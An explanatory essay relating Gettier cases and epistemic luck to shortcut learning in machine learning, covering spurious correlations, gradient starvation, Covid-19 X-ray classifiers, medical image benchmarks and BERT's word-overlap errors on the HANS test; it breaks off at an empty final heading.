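# Gettier cases in machine learning: when models are right for the wrong reasons

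## What a Gettier case is, and how the idea applies to a model

A Gettier case is a situation in which a person's belief is justified and true, but true by luck, so it does not seem to amount to knowledge. The name comes from the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, who described two such cases in a three-page paper in 1963. Others had noticed the pattern long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who around 770 described people who walk towards a mirage and find real water there under a rock. But Gettier's paper set philosophers looking for a condition that would rule out such luck, and they have not agreed on one.

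The idea has a counterpart in machine learning, where engineers fit a system to examples instead of writing out its rules. Such a system can build a long record of correct answers by a method that has little to do with why those answers are correct. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be "right for the wrong reasons" on standard tests. Whether that makes a correct answer a Gettier case depends on what kind of luck is involved and on what "belief" and "justification" could mean for a machine.

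### Justified true belief and its counterexamples

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued against the definition that a person S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. He cited close variants by A. J. Ayer, who wrote of having "the right to be sure", and Roderick Chisholm, who wrote of adequate evidence. The justification condition excludes guesses. If William flips a coin and confidently believes, with no basis, that it will land tails, he does not know that it will, even if it does.

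Gettier's argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over when a person deduces one thing from another. In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he is justified in believing it, but it is true because of coins he doesn't know he has.

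The encyclopedia article *Gettier problem* retells an older example of Bertrand Russell's. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and comes to believe that it is two o'clock. Her belief is true, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

A third example is harder to classify. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) imagined a man called Henry who drives through the countryside with his son and points out a barn. His eyesight is excellent and the barn is in full view. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that travellers always mistake for barns, but he happens to be looking at a real one. Goldman thought that most people, once they heard about the fakes, would no longer say that Henry knows it is a barn, though some philosophers dispute this. Yet Henry's evidence is no worse than it would be in an ordinary district, and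 a real barn causes his belief.

### Kinds of luck

Some kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge. Someone who happens to walk past a door may overhear a conversation and learn something from it. In *Anti-luck epistemology and pragmatic encroachment*, Pritchard (2020) calls this evidential luck, because the person is lucky to have the evidence. He distinguishes it from veritic luck, where the person is lucky that their belief is true, given how they formed it. On his account, only veritic luck rules out knowledge.

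His account of luck relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. An event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in close worlds, which differ little from ours and share the relevant starting conditions. Winning a lottery is lucky because the same ticket loses in very many close worlds. This morning's sunrise was not lucky, because it also happens in close worlds. Luck comes in degrees. Escaping a sniper's bullet that misses by inches is luckier than escaping one that misses by several feet, because the world in which the bullet hits is closer to ours.

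Pritchard and others divide veritic luck into two kinds, and the difference matters for models. In *intervening* luck, something breaks the normal link between evidence and fact, and a second accident makes the belief true anyway. The stopped clock is a clear example, because its hands no longer track the time and Alice is right only because of when she looked. Smith's coins are another. In *environmental* luck, the link holds this time, but the same method could easily have failed in those surroundings. Henry's eyes respond to a real barn, but he is in a place where sight is an unreliable way to identify barns.

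A plain guess differs from both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a card player, Dylan, who believes that the top card of a shuffled euchre deck is the jack of hearts because he is fond of jacks. The chance of that is 1 in 32, and he is right. His belief is true by luck, but it isn't a Gettier case because he had no justification for it. Similarly, a program that picks at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, but none of its correct answers will be Gettier cases.

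### Conditions that would exclude the luck

Most proposed repairs add a condition to true belief, or to justified true belief. The simplest, *no false lemmas*, requires that S not infer p from any falsehood. Under this condition, Smith's belief isn't knowledge, because he inferred it from the false claim that Jones would get the job. The condition does less well when the belief involves no inference. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James sees what looks like a dog in a field and is right that a dog is there, but he is looking at a robot that looks exactly like a dog, and the real dog is out of sight.

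A *causal* condition requires an appropriate causal link between the fact and the belief. Goldman proposed it in 1967, but his own barn example later provided evidence against it.

*Sensitivity*, which Robert Nozick defended in 1981, requires that S would not believe p if p were false. Alice fails this condition because the stopped clock would have left her believing that it was two o'clock whatever the actual time. Awkwardly, the condition also implies that someone can know one thing without knowing something else that follows from it. For example, a man in a coffee shop has a sensitive belief that he is in one, since otherwise he would be somewhere else and would know it. But his belief that he is not at home in bed, having a lifelike dream of the coffee shop, is not sensitive, because he would still hold it if he were dreaming.

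*Safety* turns the question round: could a belief formed in this way easily have been false? Write $w$ for the actual world, $N(w)$ for the worlds close to it, and $B_m(p,v)$ for the statement that in world $v$ the person believes $p$ by the method $m$ that she actually used. Her true belief is safe if and only if

$$\text{for every } v \in N(w):\quad B_m(p,v) \;\Rightarrow\; p \text{ is true in } v.$$

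This is the strong form. A weaker form requires only that p be true in nearly all the nearby worlds where she believes it. Pritchard's version gives more weight to errors in the closest worlds. Henry's belief is unsafe because on a slightly different drive he would have been looking at a papier-mâché barn front.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a gap in the safety condition with an example by Avram Hiller and Ram Neta. Suppose Smith wrongly but justifiably believes that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Because Brown has no musical talent, the inferred belief is true in every nearby world and is therefore safe. But Smith has no evidence about Brown, so he reached it by luck. The problem is worse in mathematics, where a correct answer to a sum is correct in all possible worlds, so even a coin-flipper's belief in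 it passes the safety test as written above.

One repair is to judge the method by all the answers it would give nearby, whatever they are. For a model this takes a simple form. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to input $x$ and $y(x)$ the correct answer. The answer is safe at $x$ if and only if

$$f(x') = y(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in N(x),$$

where $N(x)$ now contains $x$ itself and the inputs that could easily have come up in its place and that the model would handle in the same way. (If the system has a random element, nearby runs count as well.) The coin-flipper now fails, since the same method would easily have given a wrong answer to the next sum. Note that this is a demand on the neighbourhood of one input. A model can be right on 99 inputs in 100 overall and still be unsafe at the input in hand. And the formula is only as good as the choice of $N(x)$, which it does not settle.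 Goldman ran into the same problem with his barns. Should a fake count against Henry if the only fakes are in Sweden? He left the question open.

The last condition, that S should believe p *because* p is true, is closest to ordinary speech. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Lock remembers locking his front door this morning and checking it three times. His wife has since come home, unlocked the door and, unusually for her, locked it again when she left. John is right that the door is locked, but the locking he remembers is not the reason it is locked now.

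### Belief and justification in a model

Two kinds of system matter here. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "barn" or "no barn" for a photograph. A language model computes which piece of text is likely to come next, and further training teaches it to answer questions. Both are usually neural networks, which are layers of simple units connected by numerical weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the system's error on a collection of examples called the *training data*. Engineers then measure the system's performance on a *test set*, which contains examples kept out of training.

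Usually the test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a high score means that the model does well on similar data. Engineers call it *distribution shift* when the inputs a model receives in use differ systematically from that source. Suppose a company trains a barn classifier on photographs from a county with no fake barns and tests it on more photographs from there. The classifier may score perfectly, but neither set includes a papier-mâché front, so the score doesn't show how well it will do in Henry's district.

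We can use "model's belief" as a working term for the answer a model gives together with the internal state that produces it. The definition includes the internal state because two models may produce the same answer in different ways. It leaves open whether models have beliefs in the full sense, which is disputed. Millière and Buckner describe sceptics who consider any talk of model beliefs a category error. At the other extreme, they describe Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that anything that literally answers questions must have the beliefs that answering presupposes. Philosophers between these positions accept that language models have robust internal representations but hesitate to call them beliefs, partly because the models' answers change with the wording of the question.

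Belief-like states in a model are also hard to measure. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed that such a state should track the truth, cohere with other such states, be readable by the same method across topics, and guide the model's output. They tested popular methods for reading truth from a model's internal states and found that these did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had been fitted to.

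Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on states within the believer, such as the evidence she can bring to mind. Externalists allow outside facts to count. The best-known externalist view, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that yields a high proportion of true beliefs. Reliabilism is easier to apply to a model, since a barn classifier has a success rate but can't bring evidence to mind. Internalism is more tempting for language models because they can print reasons for their answers, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with the answers.

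Gettier cases still arise when justification is defined as reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from William Harper. Smith believes, from a thoroughly reliable source, that Jones owns a Ford. At noon a bomb destroys Jones's Ford Pinto, and at the same moment Jones wins a Ford Falcon in the state lottery. An hour later, Smith's belief is still true and reliably produced, but he does not know that Jones owns a Ford. Reliability also depends on the environment, since a process that does well in one world may do badly in another. Similarly, a test score measures a model's reliability only on inputs like those in the test set.

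### The model and the person who relies on it

Alice is in a Gettier case even though her clock has no beliefs. Similarly, a person who relies on a model can be right by luck whether or not the model believes anything. The person and the model may also differ in whether they are right by luck.

A traveller asks a chatbot when the last train leaves, and the model answers 23:10, based on a timetable that expired two years ago. The new timetable happens to keep that train, so the answer is true by luck, like the time on the stopped clock. If the traveller simply accepts the answer, her belief is true by luck too. Checking the departure board at the station would let her know when the train leaves, but it wouldn't make the model's answer any less lucky.

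The luck can also be the traveller's rather than the model's. Suppose the model looks up the current timetable and copies the time correctly, but the traveller picked its app from a store full of identical-looking imitations that make up their times. The model found the answer properly, but the traveller is in the same position as Henry, who happened to look at the one real barn among fakes. Even without the fake apps, her justification would differ from the model's, because a published test score gives her a reason to trust the answer but plays no part in how the model arrives at it.

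### Five definitions and a survey

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) treated the model itself as the knower. They restated five philosophical definitions of knowledge as conditions a language model must meet to know something, and asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate the definitions on a five-point scale. Of the 105 respondents, about half were philosophers and 36% were computer scientists. In the table, "agree" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagree" means a rating of 1 or 2.

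| Definition | A language model knows p when | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model is confident of p and of all that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes it, and some rationale for it is available | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
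| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it from a cause aimed only at truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive accuracy | p and its relevant consequences are probably true and believed | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

(Fierro and colleagues credit the justified-true-belief definition to Nozick, an odd choice given that he is known for sensitivity.)

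The definitions give different results even on trivial facts. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals under the true-belief definition, but it does under the justified-true-belief definition, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked. It also meets the predictive-accuracy definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time.

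Of the five definitions, only the virtue definition bears directly on Gettier cases. Fierro and colleagues take it from Linda Zagzebski, who devised it with such cases in mind. In her example, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but is misled by fabricated evidence against an innocent man. Someone has secretly put the real killer in the dock in his place, so the judge convicts the right man, but not because of the judge's virtue. Both groups of respondents liked this definition best or as well as any other, but it is also the hardest to apply. Fierro and colleagues say that how to test a model's predictions for intellectual virtue is an open question. The closest approach they found was a study that discarded facts a model could still predict after the researchers removed critical parts of the question, on the ground that the model must have been guessing.

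When asked whether language models know anything at present, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The groups were small, with roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, and the answers concern the models of 2024. The survey's wording may also have affected the results. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their statement of predictive accuracy put some respondents off. For brevity, they left out the requirement that a believer also accept what follows from the belief, which may have made the true-belief definition look weaker than it is.

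## How training rewards shortcuts

On the virtue definition, a model knows something only if its belief comes from a cause aimed solely at truth. Engineers train models for a narrower goal, a low average error on a set of examples. Any rule that labels those examples correctly meets that goal, whatever property of the input it depends on.

### What a low average error rewards

Suppose a company collects 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels to train a classifier to tell them apart. In 950 of the photographs, the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal's shape is the *target feature*, the property of the input that makes the label correct. The background usually matches the label but doesn't make it correct, so the link between them is a *spurious correlation*.

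In each training step, the network labels some photographs, a formula turns its errors into a single number, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers that number. Suppose increasing one weight makes the network more likely to answer "cow" when a picture contains a lot of green. This lowers the error on 475 cows standing on grass and raises it on 25 camels standing on grass, so the program increases the weight, just as it would if greenness were what made an animal a cow.

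A rule that used only the background would correctly label 95% of the photographs and about 95% of a test set from the same source. If the company instead tested it on photographs that paired animals and backgrounds at random, the rule would score 50%, no better than guessing. A second rule that used only the animal's shape might score 93% on both tests, because some animals are far away or half hidden. If the company relied on the first test, it would choose the background rule.

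The background rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that does well on the usual test data but fails when its cue and the target feature do not occur together. It identifies every cow on grass but misses every cow on sand, a difference that average accuracy does not show. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe similar errors in real classifiers, including networks that recognize cows in pastures but miss them on a beach, and that may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

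### Rules that pass one test and fail the next

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. They illustrate this with a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The ordinary test set follows the same pattern, but a shifted test set does not.

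| Kind of rule | Example | Training set | Ordinary test set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting solution | Look the picture up in a memorized list | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Go by the position of the object | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Intended solution | Go by the shape of the object | Passes | Passes | Passes |

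The network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to random guessing on the shifted set. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that people wanted it to use shape. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

A shifted test exposes only the shortcuts that fail on it, so a model that passes one may still be using a shortcut that another test would reveal. Because the moons were smaller than the stars, counting white pixels would also have worked on the first two sets. Varying the size of the objects would make pixel counting fail, but the position rule would still work.

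### Why the easier cue tends to win

A good enough rule based on the animals' shapes could classify all 1,000 photographs of cows and camels correctly, so average error alone doesn't explain why a network would rely on the background instead. Part of the explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to depend on simple features even when more complex ones are available.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows how heavily a network can rely on a simple feature. In one experiment, each example had 250 features, one simple and 249 complex, and any one of them was enough to give the right label. The trained network still separated the two classes perfectly when the researchers scrambled all 249 complex features, but its performance fell to chance when they scrambled only the simple one.

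A second part of the explanation is *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The gradient is the set of numbers used to adjust the network's weights during training. Under cross-entropy, the usual error formula for classifiers, each photograph pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. Before training, the network gives "cow" and "camel" a probability of 0.5 each, so the 1,000 photographs exert a total pull of 500 units towards the shape feature. Suppose the network then learns the background and gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever animal the background suggests. The 950 matching photographs now pull with 0.05 units each and the 50 others with 0.95 each, for a total of 95. The pull towards shape has fallen by about four-fifths before the network has learned anything about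 shape. Some pull remains, so the network may still learn the shape if it trains for longer. But if the background matched every time, the pull would shrink towards zero as the network became more confident.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) contains a theorem to this effect. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features in the training data, and let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to the second. If the features overlap in the examples and the first is stronger, so that $s_1^2 > s_2^2$, then

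$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0.$$

The stronger the first feature, the less the trained network responds to the second. The proof covers tasks with two labels and networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights. In an accompanying experiment, a small shift in the training points let a network separate two classes almost entirely by their horizontal position, and it then ignored their vertical position. Longer training and several standard remedies did not change this, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did. When the dominant feature still predicts the label when the network is in use, ignoring weaker features can help by keeping the network from fitting accidental patterns in the training set.

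More data may help a model move past a shortcut, but only if the shortcut sometimes fails. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a problem of sending the labels in the shortest possible message, which first describes a rule and then corrects its errors. Suppose, in an invented example, that a background rule is right for 95% of photographs, so its errors take about 0.29 bits per photograph to correct. If a perfect shape rule took 2,000 more bits to describe, it would shorten the message only with more than about 7,000 photographs. If the background always matched the label, the shape rule would never shorten the message. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that real networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this account predicts.

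The theory is still incomplete, partly because "simple" is hard to define. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature, so it relied on artificial data with obvious features. They define the term, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Clever Hans and his successors

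Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues mention the *blocking effect*, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts food.

The best-known case is a horse called Hans, who attracted worldwide attention in 1904 because he seemed to do arithmetic. His trainer asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. As *Gradient Starvation* recounts, people later discovered that Hans was responding to slight signals that the trainer did not know he was giving. These signals were reliable as long as the person in front of the horse knew the answer.

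Researchers speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model succeeds by relying on a cue that is merely correlated with the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

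Other cues are by-products of medical care. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks next to skin lesions, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier that responds to the drain will often be right about patients who have already been diagnosed. In tests on two large X-ray collections, performance fell when the researchers left out the images with drains.

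### Covid-19 in chest X-rays

During the first year of the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. In their first dataset, which resembled those of the earlier teams, the 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. So any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

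The networks did very well on unseen images from the same dataset, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from one region. These networks also did well on images from their own dataset and badly on images from the other. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 in it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs don't fully explain the gap.

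To find the cues, the researchers mapped the regions that contributed most to each prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted arrows, other annotations and the edges of the image. The researchers then tested some of these cues directly. Giving a negative image the kind of side marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of Covid-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the image also raised the odds, apparently because patients in the two sources had been in different positions.

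Genuine signs of the disease were available for the classifiers to learn. When the researchers trained a second system to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but it also altered markers and borders. They concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from the genuine signs.

They also warned that the result in Spain might overstate the networks' performance. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could use that difference at the new hospitals too. A test on outside data can therefore miss a shortcut if the outside data contain the same cue.

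Better data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a widely available dataset compiled by computer scientists. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither of these shortcuts, though they may have others.

### Answering from the pattern of a sentence

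In text, the cue can be a single word. Geirhos and colleagues report that BERT, an early language model from Google, could beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not". Another cue is word overlap between two sentences, and researchers built the HANS test to expose models' reliance on it.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies a less obvious cue, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. If most questions of the form "Where is Paris located?" are about geography, a model may associate the grammatical pattern itself with geographical answers. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

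In a controlled test, the researchers gave further training to three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly documented language model. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own grammatical pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% when they were phrased in a pattern from another subject. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%. It fell to 13% when they used random words in the same grammatical order, so the model was still using the words to some extent. The question about a clouded Paris is therefore a striking example rather than a typical one.

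Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers had released them. They had the models judge whether texts were positive or negative, reworded the instructions with synonyms, and compared accuracy on patterns that a model seemed to associate with the task and on patterns that it did not. Accuracy fell from 85% on the first kind of pattern to 48% on the second for OLMo-2-7B, from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini. For Llama-4-Maverick it was 33% on both.

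These figures are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. The researchers counted a pattern as associated with an item if the model had answered correctly in its exact wording, and as foreign if it had not. A model that fails with one wording will probably often fail with a close synonym of it, whatever the reason, so this way of sorting patterns produced some of the drop. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm what data those models had trained on. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

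Researchers can measure a cue exactly in artificial logic problems and then remove it. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. In randomly generated problems, the number of times the statement appeared correlated with the answer at 0.43. The researchers added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which cut the correlation to 0.08. The change raised the networks' accuracy by about 8 percentage points on problems larger and deeper than those in training, when the networks answered without writing out steps.

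### Answering questions about missing images

Recent models accept images as well as text, so researchers can test them by deleting the image and asking the question without it. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, testing six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short description of a patient with one or more images. The researchers also chose 175 of the NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table gives the percentages of correct answers with and without images for three of the models.

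| Model | NEJM, with / without | JAMA, with / without | 175 image-dependent questions, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 / 68 | 87 / 83 | 66 / 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 65 | 85 / 75 | 67 / 37 |
| OpenAI o3 | 81 / 67 | 85 / 83 | 62 / 38 |

The high scores on *JAMA* without images needn't involve a shortcut, since a doctor might also reach the diagnosis from a good description of the patient. The last column is stronger evidence of shortcuts, because all three models scored nearly twice the 20% expected from random choice on those questions without the image. GPT-4o scored only 3%, mainly because it refused to answer.

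Gu and colleagues traced part of this success to the incorrect answer options. When they replaced all four with irrelevant options from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, which is chance, while its score with images rose from 66% to 91%. Without images, GPT-5 had therefore depended on which options appeared together.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Without any images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. Some of that is chance, since a model that normally scores 60% on five-option questions would keep a third of its score by picking at random. The models also often described the missing image in confident detail. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess.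 They suspect that explicit guessing puts the model into a more cautious mode, but they did not examine its internal workings.

In another experiment, the model had no access to the target feature. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

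*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified particular cues in six sets of medical image questions, using models from the GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma families. Across 13 configurations of the openly available models, accuracy averaged 63% with the full question, 54% without the image and 30% with only the answer options. In many questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When the researchers edited the options in 306 questions to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 points and the models chose the edited wrong options more often. GPT-5.4 proposed the edits, so some may also have made the questions harder in other ways, although experts judged 142 of 150 sampled option edits medically valid.

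Both teams tried to improve their tests by removing questions that models could answer without the images. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly this way. On a microscopy benchmark, this removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random choice among five options would be expected to score 20%, so the low score can't reflect only how well the model uses images. Even if the three models had guessed independently and at random, the procedure would have discarded about half the questions. It removes questions that models answered by luck as well as those they answered through shortcuts, and the remaining questions are ones these models tend to get wrong.

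Models clearly do use images on some material, and neither team claims otherwise. On *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, the patients' own images raised the scores of leading general-purpose models by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them. The few specialist medical models that accepted images gained less than 6 points.

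## Natural language inference by word overlap

The best-documented shortcut in text arises in *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. "The nurse sold her car yesterday" entails "The nurse owned a car", contradicts "The nurse has never owned a car", and is neutral towards "The nurse needed money". In practice, a premise counts as entailing a hypothesis if a reader who accepts the premise could infer that the hypothesis is very probably true. The target feature is therefore a relation between the meanings of the two sentences.

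MNLI, a widely used dataset, has 392,702 training pairs, with hypotheses written by crowd workers. BERT scores 84% on the MNLI test set, where guessing randomly among the three labels would score about 33%. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) asked whether models achieve such scores by following much simpler rules.

### Three rules that usually work

They considered three rules. The *lexical overlap* rule predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The *subsequence* rule does so when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The *constituent* rule does so when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap. For each rule, the table gives an example where it works, an example where it fails,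 and the numbers of MNLI training pairs that support and contradict it.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
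| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Where the lexical overlap rule applies, it gives the right answer 89% of the time, and the two narrower rules are right about 95% of the time. As with the cows and camels, the average error is low, so training does little to push a model toward a better rule.

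In 133 of the 261 counterexamples to lexical overlap, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle all of these while still relying on word overlap, by adding a second crude rule to answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation. That leaves 128 counterexamples, such as one where the premise says consistency is a subcategory of accuracy and the hypothesis reverses the two.

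The pairs with full overlap make up only 0.6% of the training set, so they may not fully explain the habit. A model could also learn a looser rule from the rest of the data, that entailment is more likely when two sentences share more words.

### The HANS test

The MNLI test set resembles the training set, so it can't show whether a model relies on these rules. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which each rule predicts "entailment" for every pair written to test it and is wrong on half of them. For each rule they wrote five sentence templates in which the premise entails the hypothesis and five in which it doesn't. A program filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, giving 30,000 pairs.

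To make the test fair, they chose nouns that could plausibly go with any of the verbs, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, like a book reading a student. Where an example depended on how a verb can be used, they chose verbs that are used that way at least 50 times in MNLI. Because the difference between "contradiction" and "neutral" was often unclear in these sentences, they also merged the two into a single label, "non-entailment", which means random guessing scores 50%.

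On the entailed pairs, BERT was right 95% of the time for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequences and 98% for constituents. On the non-entailed pairs, the figures were 16%, 4% and 16%. Three older models did even worse on average on those pairs, scoring between 1% and 11%. One of them received no information about word order, so it could not have distinguished the doctors visiting the lawyer from the lawyer visiting the doctors.

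People also make mistakes on these sentences. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). BERT almost always erred by labeling non-entailed pairs as entailed, as one would expect from a model that follows word-overlap rules.

BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI had not been enough for BERT to learn how to use this information for inference.

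### What makes an answer correct and what produces it

In the MNLI pair "I don't care" and "I care", the premise negates the hypothesis, so the correct label is "contradiction". The overlap rule wrongly predicts "entailment" because the premise contains both words of the hypothesis. A model that answers "contradiction" must therefore be responding to something else, but that might only be the presence of "don't" in the premise and its absence from the hypothesis. One could test for this negation rule with the premise "I don't care that she left" and the hypothesis "She left". The rule would still give "contradiction", although the premise implies that she left. HANS contains no such pairs, so the negation rule remains a conjecture about how the model reached its answer to the first pair.

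For another kind of answer, HANS provides the comparison. MNLI-trained BERT answered "entailment" on practically all of the 1,000 pairs like this one:

- *Premise:* The authors were supported by the tourists.
- *Hypothesis:* The tourists supported the authors.

The answer is correct because both sentences have the tourists giving the support and the authors receiving it. But BERT also answered "entailment" on practically all of the 1,000 pairs like this one, where the hypothesis reverses the roles:

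- *Premise:* The senators were helped by the managers.
- *Hypothesis:* The senators helped the managers.

The answer about the tourists is correct because of who did what to whom, but BERT gave the same answer when the roles were reversed. The passive wasn't the cue either, because BERT made the same mistake with active sentences, such as the one about the doctors and the lawyer. BERT also doesn't answer "entailment" to everything, since it could not then score 84% on MNLI. The remaining candidate is word overlap, which all these pairs share. An ordinary test would count the answer about the tourists as correct.

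### Training on counterexamples

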